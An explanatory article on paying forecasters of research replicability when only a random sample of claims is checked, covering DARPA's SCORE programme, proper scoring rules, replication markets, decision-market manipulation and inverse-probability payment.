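# Scoring forecasts of research quality when only a random sample of claims is checked

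## The problem: many claims, few checks

Partial resolution is a way of collecting forecasts about research when testing most of the findings would cost too much. An organiser asks people how likely each of many published findings is to hold up, tests a randomly chosen few, and pays the forecasters based only on those results. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a large trial of the idea from 2019 through its SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). DARPA wanted a confidence score for each of about 3,000 findings from the social and behavioural sciences. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, expected SCORE to repeat only about 100 of the studies with new data, and about 150 more with existing data.

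Other planning figures differed slightly. *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (Dreber, 2019) told prospective forecasters that an independent team would pick about 200 findings to test, while *Are replication rates the same across academic fields* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) put the share of findings to be tested at about 5%. On any of these figures, more than nine in ten forecasts would never be checked against a result.

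Few claims are checked because replication is slow and expensive. *The second half of harness design* (2026) cites a project in cancer biology in which replicating a paper cost US$52,574 and took 197 weeks on average. At that price, 3,000 replications would cost about $158 million. This is only a rough guide, since much of social science doesn't need laboratories as cancer biology does, but testing everything would be impractical at any plausible price. Forecasting is quicker, and the SCORE forecasters worked through about 300 findings a month. Liu and colleagues proposed the same approach for machine learning, where a single conference, AAAI 2020, received more than 8,800 submissions.

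### What a forecast is about

Here, a claim is a single stated finding that a forecast is about and that a test could support or contradict. "Students who take notes by hand remember more of a lecture than students who type" is a claim, but "Note-taking matters" is too vague to be one. A check is any resource-intensive procedure that settles a claim for payment purposes, such as a repeat of the experiment, a rerun of the code or an expert audit. A claim is resolved once the organiser has checked it, and forecasts on it can then earn money. The verification budget is the money, labour or computing available for checks in a given period.

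A forecast of research quality is then a probability. Someone who reports 0.7 for a claim gives it a 70% chance of passing a stated check. The forecaster has to know which check, because there are several and they give different answers. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) separates three:

- Reproduction repeats the same analysis on the same data.
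- Robustness testing keeps the data and tries other analyses that a reasonable researcher could have chosen.
- Replication asks the same question of independent data, either from a new experiment or from a source that the first study did not use, such as economic figures for later years.

Older writing uses these words more loosely. For example, the Center's own Reproducibility Project: Psychology collected new data, so in current terms it was a replication project.

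SCORE ran all three kinds of check, and the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports the results. Analysts reproduced 74% of 143 papers at least approximately, and 54% precisely. To test robustness, at least five independent analysts reanalyzed the data behind each of 100 papers. Of their analyses, 74% led to the original conclusion, but only 34% came within a narrow margin of the original effect size. Replication succeeded for 49% of 164 papers. A forecaster who gave every paper a 0.7 chance of passing would have been about right for approximate reproduction but far too high for replication.

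Whether a claim counts as replicated depends on the criterion used. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied 13 criteria to the SCORE replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The forecasting questions in SCORE fixed one criterion in advance, which required the new study to find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The threshold was the usual p < 0.05, meaning that a result at least as extreme would turn up less than one time in twenty if there were no real effect.

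### Paying for an honest number

Suppose a forecaster believes that a claim has a 70% chance of replicating. The organiser sees only the number the forecaster reports, not the belief itself. If the payment formula is a poor one, the forecaster may earn more by reporting a number other than 70%.

A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) defines a rule as proper if no report has a higher expected payment than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the claim holds up and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so an organiser might pay each forecaster $1 minus the score.

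The forecaster who believes 0.7 can compare an honest report with a bolder one:

| Report | Score if the claim replicates (70% likely) | Score if it fails (30% likely) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Reporting 0.9 does slightly better when the claim replicates and much worse when it fails. On average it costs 0.04, or four cents of the dollar. The same holds for any belief p and any report r, because the expected Brier score works out as

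p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster cannot control the first part, which reflects how uncertain the claim is. The second part is zero only when the forecaster's report equals their belief.

This works because the gap is squared. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7, 0.34 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1. Anyone with a belief above one half would have a reason to claim certainty.

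The argument depends on forecasters wanting the highest expected payment and having no other stake in the result. A forecaster who dislikes risk, or whose friend wrote the paper, may report a number that differs from what they believe.

### Betting on a claim

A prediction market estimates the same probability through trading. In a market on replication, a share pays $1 if the claim replicates and nothing if it fails. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% values the share at 70 cents, so buying it at 55 cents brings an expected profit of 15 cents. Purchases push the price up, and sales by traders who think it is too high push it down. When trading settles, the price is only a rough consensus on the probability, because wealthy or confident traders move it more than timid ones do. Reading the price as a probability is safer when everyone starts with the same funds and individual bets are small.

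A market on an obscure psychology paper may have few traders, and a buyer could wait a long time for a seller. Most replication markets therefore use an automated market maker, a program that will always trade at a price it calculates from the shares it has sold so far. Under the usual formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, the price of a "yes" share is

e^(q/b) / (e^(q/b) + 1),

where q is the number of shares sold minus the number bought back, and b is a constant that the organiser sets. The price starts at 0.5, rises with each purchase and falls with each sale, and a larger b makes it move more slowly.

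With b at 100, a trader who believes the claim has a 0.7 probability of replicating, and who has the funds, would buy about 85 shares for about 51 points. This would raise the price to 0.70, where the trader would no longer expect to profit from buying more. The trader gains about 34 points if the claim replicates and loses 51 if it fails, for an expected profit of about 8 points.

A proper scoring rule would produce these same gains and losses. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes each trade as a new forecast that replaces the last one. The trader collects the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old, using a rule based on the logarithm of the probability instead of the squared gap. So the incentive for one forecaster to be honest also applies to a crowd, at least for people who trade once and do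 not try to mislead later traders. The organiser's loss depends only on the first and last prices, not on how many people trade in between. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) notes that the market maker's worst possible loss is bounded even if the traders are perfectly informed. In the example, that bound is about 69 points per claim.

### From a proposal to the first replication markets

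The economist Robin Hanson had argued for betting on science long before, complaining that an academic career depends more on persuading colleagues today than on being right later. He first made the case at a conference on gambling, in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), and the journal *Social Epistemology* published *Could gambling save science* in 1995. The economist Edward Leamer had floated a similar scheme in 1986, as Hanson later acknowledged on the blog Overcoming Bias.

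Hanson's remedy was a betting market on each disputed question, with the current odds treated as the consensus. One of his examples was Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed during his lifetime. Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds that implied at least a 20% chance of being right. His opponents would then have had to accept that figure or bet money to lower it, because ridicule alone would not have changed the odds.

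One of the more than thirty objections the paper addresses is that judging a scientific question may cost more than the bets on it are worth. Hanson's answer was an "audit lottery". Suppose that a market holds $10, that at most a tenth of it may be spent on judging, and that the judge charges $5. The market stakes the whole $10 on a gamble with about a one-in-five chance of turning it into $50. If the gamble fails, every share becomes worthless and no judging is needed. If it succeeds, every share is worth five times as much, and a tenth of the $50 pays the judge. This is a simple example of partial resolution, because a random draw decides whether a check takes place and larger payments make up for the times when it does not.

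The first replication markets came more than two decades after Hanson's conference paper. They began with a conversation in a bar, according to Ed Yong in *The Atlantic*, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *gambling can save science* (2015). Anna Dreber was describing a psychology result that seemed to her "cute, but unlikely to be true", and Thomas Pfeiffer brought up Hanson's paper.

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on 44 studies from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, one batch in November 2012 and another in October 2014. Each batch had just under 50 active traders, who received $100 each and had two weeks to trade. Replication teams finished 41 of the studies in time. If a final price above 50 cents counts as a prediction that the finding would replicate, the markets were right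 on 29 of the 41, or 71%, whereas the average answer in a survey before trading was right on 58%. The 71% is less impressive given that only 16 of the findings replicated, so predicting failure for every study would have been right on 25, or 61%.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence by pooling these markets with three similar projects, for 103 findings in all. Market prices correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate 73% of the time. About half of the findings replicated, so making the same prediction for every finding would have been right only about half the time. The prices were also too high, averaging 0.63 when only 49% of the findings replicated. Traders were better at telling stronger findings from weaker ones than at estimating how many would fail.

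### What changes when most claims go unchecked

In all four of those projects, traders bet on findings that someone already planned to replicate. Dreber and colleagues saw that this limited the method, since markets don't reduce the number of replications needed if every claim still has to be replicated. They suggested running markets on many studies and replicating a random subset after trading closed. SCORE took up that plan on a much larger scale.

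Forecasts may not stay honest under such a plan. When people make their forecasts, each claim has only some probability of being checked, called its selection probability and written π. Liu and colleagues pointed out that traders who can guess which claims will be checked may concentrate on those and neglect the rest. The problem is worse if prices influence the choice, because a trader may manipulate a price to get a claim checked when he or she stands to win on it. Their solution was to choose the claims at random and scale up payments on the checked claims to account for π.

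An honest forecaster may also put little effort into a forecast. In the Brier example, a good forecast earned four cents on the dollar more than a poor one. If the organiser checks one claim in twenty without raising the payment, the expected difference falls to a fifth of a cent, though the paper takes just as long to read. Larger payments restore the average, but forecasters then face a lottery with a long wait, as SCORE's replication results took about a year to arrive. Hanson identified risk aversion as the main limit on audit lotteries, because most people would rather have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand dollars than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion.

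Someone also has to decide how many checks to fund. From replications of 164 papers, SCORE estimated an overall success rate of 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 55%. That is precise enough to describe a literature, but it is harder to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one with the same evidence, especially if each made forecasts for only a fraction of the checked papers.

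## Why a random draw can keep every forecast honest

Suppose an organiser collects forecasts on 3,000 claims, closes forecasting, and then draws 150 claims at random for checking. Every claim has a selection probability of π = 0.05. Forecasters earn $1 minus the Brier score on each claim drawn and nothing on the others.

A forecaster who gives a claim a 70% chance of holding up can compare three reports:

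| Report | Expected pay if a check is certain | Expected pay at π = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $0.79 | $0.0395 |
| 0.9 | $0.75 | $0.0375 |
| 1.0 | $0.70 | $0.0350 |

The random draw cuts the expected pay for every possible report to a twentieth, so the honest report still has the highest expected pay. This holds for any belief and any proper scoring rule, because multiplying a set of numbers by the same positive amount doesn't change which is largest. It also holds for all 3,000 claims at once, because the forecaster's total expected pay is the sum of the expected pay for each claim, which is highest when the report on that claim is honest.

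The organiser doesn't have to raise the payments to get this result. Paying twenty times as much on each checked claim would restore the average payment, but the best report is 0.7 either way. The chance of being checked could also differ between claims, say 10% in psychology and 2% in economics, as long as the organiser fixed these chances in advance and no forecast could change them.

Unequal chances affect where people put their effort, as Liu and colleagues warned. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the organiser to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question from each midterm. To keep students from neglecting the questions less likely to be graded, the assistant can give every question some chance of being graded and divide the score on the graded question by its chance.

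The draw should come after forecasting closes. If the organiser draws the claims earlier and a forecaster sees the list, that forecaster knows that every claim not on it has a selection probability of zero, and can report anything on those claims without affecting their score.

### When prices influence the draw

A funder might prefer to check the most promising claims before building on them, or the claims with prices near 50%, where the result is hardest to guess. Prices would then influence which claims are checked, which turns the prediction markets into a decision market. Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. In his version, the organiser runs one market for each possible action, takes the action with the best forecast, and cancels all bets on the others.

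*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how this design can reward a false report. Its example is about hiring a software developer, but it also applies to research claims. Suppose claim A trades at 60% and claim B at 80%, and the organiser can check only one claim and will choose the one with the higher price when trading closes. The last forecaster to trade agrees with B's price but believes A has a 70% chance of holding up.

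An honest forecaster would raise A to 70% and leave B alone. The organiser would then check B and cancel the bets on A, and the forecaster would earn nothing because they hadn't improved B's price. The forecaster does better by also pushing B down to 65%. A then has the higher price, so the organiser checks A and rewards the forecaster for improving its price. Under the Brier score this reward averages 0.01, the squared gap between 0.6 and 0.7. The forecaster loses nothing for the false report on B, because the organiser cancels those bets. The organiser ends up with a price for B that is 15 points too low and no check that could expose the error.

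A false report can also be too high. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, repeat an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who first analysed this problem in 2010. A trader believes that two options have an 80% and a 75% chance of success, but the market prices them at 80% and 30%. Correcting the second price to 75% would earn the trader nothing, because the first option would still be chosen. Raising it from 30% to 81% instead gets the second option chosen, and the trader expects to gain about 0.20 on the Brier score. Later traders with the same beliefs would earn nothing by lowering the price to 75%, so the wrong price may last until the market closes.

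Adding some randomness does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose that in the first example the organiser gives the claim with the higher price a 90% chance of being checked and the other claim a 10% chance. An honest forecaster has an expected gain of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. A forecaster who pushes B down to 65% has a 90% chance of gaining on A and a 10% chance of losing on B because of the false report. The expected gain from lying is 0.00675, almost seven times the expected gain from honesty.

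Chen and Kash found a case in which a random draw leads a trader to erase correct information. The chance of choosing each option is proportional to its price, and the payment rule would keep a lone forecaster honest. The prices are 80% and 70%, and the trader believes both are correct. The trader's most profitable move is to set both prices to 75%, which hides that one option is better. Each trader must pay off the score of the forecast they replace. In this example, that payment is smaller on average for the weaker option, so the trader gains by making the two options equally likely to be chosen.

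### Dividing the payment by the selection probability

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to start with any strictly proper scoring rule s and divide the payment on a checked claim by the chance that the claim had of being selected:

S = s / π.

Inverse-probability payment divides the ordinary score for a selected claim by the claim's chance of selection. A forecaster receives ten times the ordinary score if the claim had a 10% chance of selection, and about 1.1 times if it had a 90% chance.

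The proof is short. Write s̄ᵢ(rᵢ) for the ordinary score that a forecaster expects from reporting rᵢ on claim i, if a check takes place. The check takes place with probability πᵢ, and the payment is then 1/πᵢ times the ordinary score. The expected payment on the claim is therefore

πᵢ × (1/πᵢ) × s̄ᵢ(rᵢ) = s̄ᵢ(rᵢ).

The selection probability cancels, so the forecaster's expected total score is the sum of the s̄ᵢ(rᵢ) over all claims. This is what the forecaster would expect if the organiser checked every claim and gave each the ordinary score. A report may still change which claims are likely to be selected, but this no longer affects the expected total. Only the reward for accuracy remains, and a strictly proper rule makes that largest when every report is honest.

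The formula reverses the incentive in the example with a 90% and a 10% chance:

| Forecaster's choice | Expected gain, ordinary score | Expected gain, score divided by π |
|---|---|---|
| Raise A to 70%, leave B at 80% | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Raise A to 70%, push B down to 65% | 0.00675 | −0.0125 |

With inverse-probability payment, the improvement to A raises the expected payment by 0.01 whether A has a 10% or a 90% chance of selection. The false report on B lowers it by 0.0225, because B's payment is ten times as large to offset its small chance of being checked.

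In a market, π depends on the closing prices, so only the last trader might know it when trading. The proof does not require traders to know π. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) explain in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that traders only need to trust that every option has some chance of selection. Chen and colleagues (2014) note that the organiser can even wait for the final prices before choosing the probabilities, as long as none is zero and the payments use the same probabilities as the draw.

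### Why every claim needs some chance of a check

Chen and colleagues' second theorem is that no payment formula can keep every forecast honest if some claims have no chance of being checked. Suppose that an organiser never checks a claim whose closing price is below 10%, and that later traders will leave claim C at 5% whatever earlier forecasters report. Two of those earlier forecasters agree about every other claim, but one gives C a 5% chance of holding up and the other gives it 60%.

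If both forecasters submit the same set of reports, they expect the same pay, because they disagree only about C and no payment depends on how a check of C turns out. This is true of any set of reports, so whichever set is best for one forecaster is also best for the other. But if both were honest, they would submit different numbers for C, so no formula can make honesty strictly best for both.

Dividing by π works when every claim has a positive chance of being selected. A formula that makes honesty strictly best in a market therefore exists if and only if this condition holds.

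The theorem doesn't mean that forecasters will profit from lying about C. A flat fee, for example, gives them no reason to lie, but an organiser who wants usable forecasts on thousands of unchecked claims also needs to give them a reason to think carefully. Partial resolution can do this because forecasters choose their numbers while a check is still possible, even though most claims are never checked. An organiser who thinks that checking claims priced below 10% is a poor use of money can keep the incentive by giving them a 1% chance of selection, but cutting them from the draw removes it. Forecasters also have no such incentive on claims that nobody can check.

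Othman and Sandholm had already shown that no scoring rule can keep a market's forecasts honest if the organiser always picks the option with the highest forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the result to every policy that can leave an option with no chance of being picked.

Othman and Sandholm found a partial solution for a single forecaster. The organiser checks the claim with the highest report r, pays 2r − r² if it holds up, and charges r² if it fails. A forecaster who reports a true belief q on that claim expects to earn q². With beliefs of 70% and 80%, the forecaster expects 0.64 if the stronger claim is checked and only 0.49 if the weaker one is, and so reports 0.8 on the stronger claim and something lower on the weaker one. But any report below 0.8 on the weaker claim pays the same. Chen and Kash call a rule like this quasi-strictly proper, meaning that honesty is strictly best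 only on the options that the organiser might choose. This is a poor fit for a programme that collects forecasts mainly for the claims it won't check, because the rule doesn't specifically reward honest reports on those claims. The solution also fails in a market, where a trader earns the improvement on the previous price instead of q².

### Asking only for a recommendation

Some decision makers need only one good option. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an organiser who asks an expert which action to take and always follows the advice. They prove that a payment rule can strictly reward an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of its expected value, but cannot also strictly reward further detail about what might happen. If the organiser paid for more detail, the expert would have a reason to recommend the action whose outcome is easiest to predict. Under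 the ordinary Brier score, for instance, an expert could get a perfect score of 1 by recommending a claim that is certain to fail, but would expect only 0.79 for a claim with a 70% chance of holding up.

Their solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays $1 if the recommended claim holds up, and the share price rises steadily from zero to $1 as the expert buys. An expert who believes the claim has an 80% chance of holding up will buy until the price reaches 80 cents, which reveals the belief. Owning shares also gives the expert a reason to recommend the best claim available. In this simple case, the expert's gains and losses are exactly half of those under Othman and Sandholm's formula, so the two schemes create the same incentives. With several experts, nobody may sell shares short, because a person who profits from failure has a reason to give bad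 advice.

This scheme needs no random draw and would suit a funder choosing one finding as the basis for a clinical trial, but it would not have given DARPA a confidence score for each of 3,000 claims. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that inverse-probability payment has the advantage of being able to reward honest forecasts on every option, though they are wary of randomising and of the larger payments that come with it.

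### How large the payments can get

Under inverse-probability payment, a forecast that would ordinarily earn up to $1 can earn up to $20 when the claim's selection probability π is 0.05, $100 when it is 0.01 and $1,000 when it is 0.001. The average payment stays the same, but the largest possible payment grows as 1/π. If price changes can push a claim's selection probability arbitrarily close to zero, there is no limit to what the organiser might owe. Chen and colleagues show that this is true of every strictly proper decision market, not only those that pay s/π, at least when the payment varies smoothly with the report.

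*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes a trade-off for an organiser who randomises. The organiser must sometimes choose an option that the forecasts rate as inferior, and lowering the probability of that choice increases both the variance of the payments and the worst-case loss.

The problem is much milder when every claim has the same chance of being checked and the organiser fixes the number of checks. If the organiser refunds bets on unchecked claims and multiplies gains and losses on checked ones by 20, a logarithmic market maker with b at 100 can lose up to about 1,386 points on each checked claim, instead of about 69. But the organiser checks only 150 claims, so the total loss can't exceed about 208,000 points, the same limit as for 3,000 ordinary markets. If the organiser instead made a separate 5% draw for each claim, the number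 of checks would vary, with a standard deviation of about 12. An unlucky draw of 174 claims would raise the limit by 16%.

When prices influence the draw, the organiser has to set a minimum probability for every claim. When only one option will be chosen, Chen and colleagues calculate this minimum by dividing the largest payment the ordinary score could require by the available budget. With a largest payment of $100 and a budget of $2,000, each claim must have at least a 5% chance. If there are two claims, the organiser can give the preferred one up to 95%. If there are 30, the minimum chances add up to 150%, which is impossible, so the organiser would need a budget of at least $3,000.

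Forecasters may also doubt that the draw is random. Chen and colleagues point out that a manager who runs a market to find the faster developer must be willing to hire the slower one some of the time, which they call "simply not credible behavior". The manager gains little from hiring the slower developer. A research programme can more credibly promise a random draw, because checking an unpromising claim still produces a result, and a random sample lets the programme estimate how many of the unchecked claims would hold up.

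### Refunding unchecked bets or keeping the money

The organiser must also decide what happens to bets on unchecked claims. One option is to refund them and scale up the gains and losses on checked claims. Another is to sell shares that pay 1/π if the claim is drawn for checking and holds up, and nothing otherwise. The buyer then loses the purchase price whenever the claim goes unchecked. Hanson's audit lottery was an early version of the second design.

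Wang and Pfeiffer prove that the two designs offer the same expected pay. Suppose that π is 0.05, a share costs 55 cents, and the buyer believes that the claim has a 70% chance of holding up:

| What happens | Probability | Refund design | No-refund design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 95% | $0 | −$0.55 |
| Check, and the claim holds up | 3.5% | +$9.00 | +$19.45 |
| Check, and the claim fails | 1.5% | −$11.00 | −$0.55 |
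| Expected gain | | $0.15 | $0.15 |

The buyer's expected gain is 15 cents, as it would be in an ordinary market where a check was certain, but the risks with and without refunds are quite different. With refunds, the buyer usually gets the money back but may end up owing $11 on a share that cost 55 cents, so the organiser has to collect deposits or chase debts. Without refunds, the buyer can't lose more than the 55 cents, but loses it more than 96% of the time. The standard deviation of the buyer's gain is about $2.15 with refunds and $3.68 without.

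Scaling is essential without refunds, but optional with them when every claim has the same chance of being drawn. If an unrefunded share paid only $1, it would be worth 3.5 cents to someone who believes the claim has a 70% chance of holding up, because the claim has only a 3.5% chance of both being drawn and holding up. Nobody would pay 55 cents for the share, and its price would no longer indicate the probability that the claim holds up.

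The no-refund design moves risk from the traders to the organiser. An ordinary market maker's loss is limited because, as a trader keeps buying, the price of a share approaches the $1 that it might pay. Here the price also approaches $1, but the share might pay $20, so the organiser's possible loss keeps growing as a trader buys more shares in one claim. Wang and Pfeiffer show that no sum set aside in advance is certain to cover what the organiser would owe.

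Traders can also gamble on the draw itself by buying a "yes" share and a "no" share in the same claim. The pair costs $1 and pays $20 if the claim is checked, whatever the result, and nothing otherwise. Buying the pair leaves the price unchanged and has an expected gain of zero.

Traders can use these pairs to transfer risk. In the example above, a trader who buys one "yes" share for 55 cents and sells 0.55 of a pair short gets exactly the payoffs of the refund design. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could sell the pairs, which would limit the organiser's losses while ordinary traders still risked only what they had paid. Hanson similarly proposed in 1990 that investors insure themselves against an audit lottery by betting on the other side of the same gamble.

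### What the proofs assume

All of these results are about averages and assume risk-neutral forecasters, who value a sure 79 cents the same as a one-in-twenty chance of $15.80.

The proofs also apply to only one report at a time. A trader who can return to the market may do better by misleading others first. For example, a trader who gives a claim a 70% chance could sell it down from 60% to 40%, wait for others to follow, and then buy at the lower price. Ordinary prediction markets have the same weakness, and dividing by π does not remove it. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that the price can still come to reflect traders' information under certain conditions. An organiser can avoid the problem by collecting a single sealed forecast from each person.

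Forecasters must also have no outside interest in the result. A uniform draw helps a little, because an author who fears a replication can't make one less likely by misreporting. But the author may still want a high published forecast, and may value it more than the forecasting reward. If forecasts influence which claims get checked, the author has a second reason to misreport.

One response is to compensate experts for their losses when the decision maker takes an action they dislike, as in the rules by Craig Boutilier that Chen and colleagues describe. To set the right amount, an organiser would need a good estimate of what each author stood to lose. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) offers a formula for spending a limited budget. It concentrates the reward for accuracy where a small change in a report would most affect the decision. If the chance of a check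 rose sharply between prices of 40% and 60%, a misreport in that range would reduce the forecaster's reward by more than one of the same size between 70% and 90%.

The organiser has to know the selection probabilities to divide by them, but mistakes in them matter less in the refund design. Suppose the organiser announces π = 0.05 for every claim, but a forecaster suspects the real figure is 0.025. With refunds, this halves the expected pay for every report, so honest reporting is still best. Without refunds, it halves the value of the share, so someone who believes a claim has a 70% chance will pay no more than 35 cents for a "yes" share. If the error varies with the prices, it can distort reports even with refunds, because forecasters again gain by making some claims more likely to be selected.

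Finally, nobody should be able to predict or influence the draw. If replication teams choose the claims that look weakest, a forecaster who would give a typical claim a 70% chance of replicating should report a lower number, since payment depends only on the claims the teams chose. That forecast would be an honest estimate for the weak-looking claims, but it would understate the chances of the unchecked ones. Under Hanson's proposal, a separate "randomness checker" was responsible for preventing this kind of interference, and anyone who offered to run an audit lottery needed its approval.

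## Effort, risk and prizes when few claims are paid

A random draw gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, but they can form that belief in seconds. A forecaster who glances at a title, thinks "maybe 50%" and reports 50% has been honest. If the organiser wants forecasts from people who have read the paper, reading it has to raise their expected prize money by enough to justify the effort.

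Suppose that careful reading costs a forecaster c dollars' worth of time and improves their expected Brier score by g. The organiser pays m dollars per unit of score and checks each claim with probability π. Reading then raises the forecaster's expected pay by π × m × g, so it is worth the trouble only if

π × m × g ≥ c.

Under the Brier score, g is the average squared distance by which reading moves the forecaster's belief. If the forecaster starts at 50% and reading is equally likely to move them to 70% or 30%, g is 0.2², or 0.04. Suppose reading takes $5 worth of time and π is 1/30, roughly SCORE's plan to replicate 100 of 3,000 claims with new data. Then m must be at least 5 × 30 / 0.04, or $3,750. If the organiser checked every claim, $125 would be enough, and inverse-probability payment multiplies this amount by 30. If a paper moves the forecaster by only 10 points, g is a quarter as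 large and m must be at least $15,000.

### Paying for reading instead of guessing

Most of that money doesn't reward reading. At $3,750 per unit, a forecaster who reports 50% without opening the paper earns $93.75 per claim on average, and a careful reader earns $98.75. The organiser could pay only for the improvement on a 50% guess, or offer a simple bet on whether the claim will hold up. Each of the payments below makes reading worth $5 more than guessing. The amounts are for a forecaster who has read the paper and believes 70%:

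| Payment on a checked claim | If the claim holds up | If it fails | Average pay per claim at π = 1/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,750 × (1 − Brier score) | $3,412.50 | $1,912.50 | $98.75 |
| $3,750 × (0.25 − Brier score) | $600 | −$900 | $5.00 |
| $750 for picking the right result | $750 | $0 | $17.50 |

The second payment is the cheapest, but the forecaster may owe $900. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, look for the cheapest rule under which the forecaster never owes anything. When a claim can only hold up or fail, their solution is a choice between two bets, as in the third row.

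The bet is cheap because it only reveals which side a forecaster favours. A forecaster who believes 60% and one who believes 90% both bet on the claim holding up, and the organiser can't tell them apart. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) get a similar result for forecasters who dislike risk when payments have a fixed maximum. Under the rule that motivates the most effort, payments depend only on the outcome and on whether the report is above or below the forecaster's starting belief.

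Both results assume the organiser knows what forecasters believe before they read. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) shows that two ordinary scoring rules, the quadratic (Brier) and the logarithmic, each motivate forecasters best in some settings where the organiser knows less.

Paying for each claim separately may also be inefficient. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that averaging separate scores is far from the best way to reward effort on several questions, and that a rule based on the highest score does much better. That rule in effect lets forecasters choose which question counts. To use it for research claims, the organiser would have to check the claim each forecaster was surest about instead of a random sample.

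### A lottery with long odds

A forecaster who covers 10 claims at π = 1/30 has about a 71% chance of seeing none of them resolved ((29/30)¹⁰). Under the first payment in the table, the forecaster earns about $988 on average, with a standard deviation of about $1,730. Reading all 10 papers carefully raises the average by only $50.

People who dislike risk may move their reports towards 50%. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success, and the Brier rule pays up to $100. An honest report pays $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, for an average of $81.25. Reporting 50% pays $75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer the certain $75.

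The size of this distortion depends on the stakes. Liu and Saona use exponential utility, in which z dollars are worth −e^(−θz) to the forecaster and a larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk. Under the Brier score, the best report r for someone who believes p then satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(r / (1 − r)) = θm(2r − 1).

A forecaster with risk aversion θ = 0.001 would just accept a coin toss to win $1,000 or lose $490. If the organiser checks every claim and pays $125 per unit of score, this forecaster reports a 70% belief as 69%. At $3,750 per unit, they report a 70% belief as 57% and a 30% belief as 43%, so a 40-point difference between two claims shrinks to about 15 points.

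The distortion comes from multiplying the payment by 30 to keep people reading. The low chance of a check would not cause it by itself. A forecaster earns nothing on an unchecked claim, whatever they report, so the best report depends only on what happens if the claim is checked.

Some evidence suggests that people mind long odds less than this calculation implies. Ahles, Palma and Drichoutis (2024), in *Testing the effectiveness of lottery incentives in online experiments*, asked people to bid for a steak. Every bid counted in one group, and only a random fraction counted in the others. *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (2024) reports that the bids were no different when only one in ten or one in a hundred counted. *Leaving Money on the Table* (2025) offered survey participants a choice between a guaranteed $5 gift card and a one-in-twenty chance of a $100 card, which have the same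 expected value. More than twice as many chose the lottery as chose the guaranteed card. March, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well*, compared the effects of larger payoffs and better odds and, as the title indicates, favoured larger payoffs.

However, bidding on a steak or filling in a survey takes little work. These studies suggest that a lottery could attract participants to a forecasting programme, but not that it would get them to read dozens of papers carefully.

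### Waiting for the money

Delaying payment also weakens the reward for effort. If a forecaster values $1.10 next year the same as $1 today, a one-year wait raises the minimum m from $3,750 to $4,125. A risk-neutral forecaster paid by a scoring rule would still report honestly, because a delay reduces the value of every payment by the same proportion, as the random draw does.

Market prices are more vulnerable to delayed payment. A trader with the same preferences who gives a claim a 95% chance would pay at most 86 cents now for a "yes" share that pays $1 in a year. The same trader would pay at most 4.5 cents for a "no" share, and so would buy one only if the "yes" price were above 95.5 cents. At a "yes" price of 88 cents, the trader would think the price too low but buy neither share, because the expected gain isn't worth tying up the money for a year. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction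 Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found this pattern in a large set of market transactions. Prices were fairly accurate close to the payout date, but further ahead they were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones.

Paying interest on the money would remove much of this bias. Traders who can use their funds only inside the market also have less reason to hold back, though they may still lose interest in a market that pays out a year later.

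### Three ways to reduce the risk

An organiser can ask each forecaster to cover more claims. At π = 1/30, the chance that none of a forecaster's claims is resolved falls from 71% with 10 claims to 36% with 30 and 3% with 100. Earnings become steadier relative to their average, but the stakes on each resolved claim don't change, so under exponential utility forecasters shade their reports as much as before. They also have more to read, and 100 careful readings would take $500 worth of each forecaster's time.

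Pooling over several rounds has a similar effect. Someone who covers 10 claims in each of three rounds has the same 36% chance of seeing none resolved as someone who covers 30 at once. This spreads out the reading, but forecasters wait longer to be paid if the organiser holds back payment until the last round.

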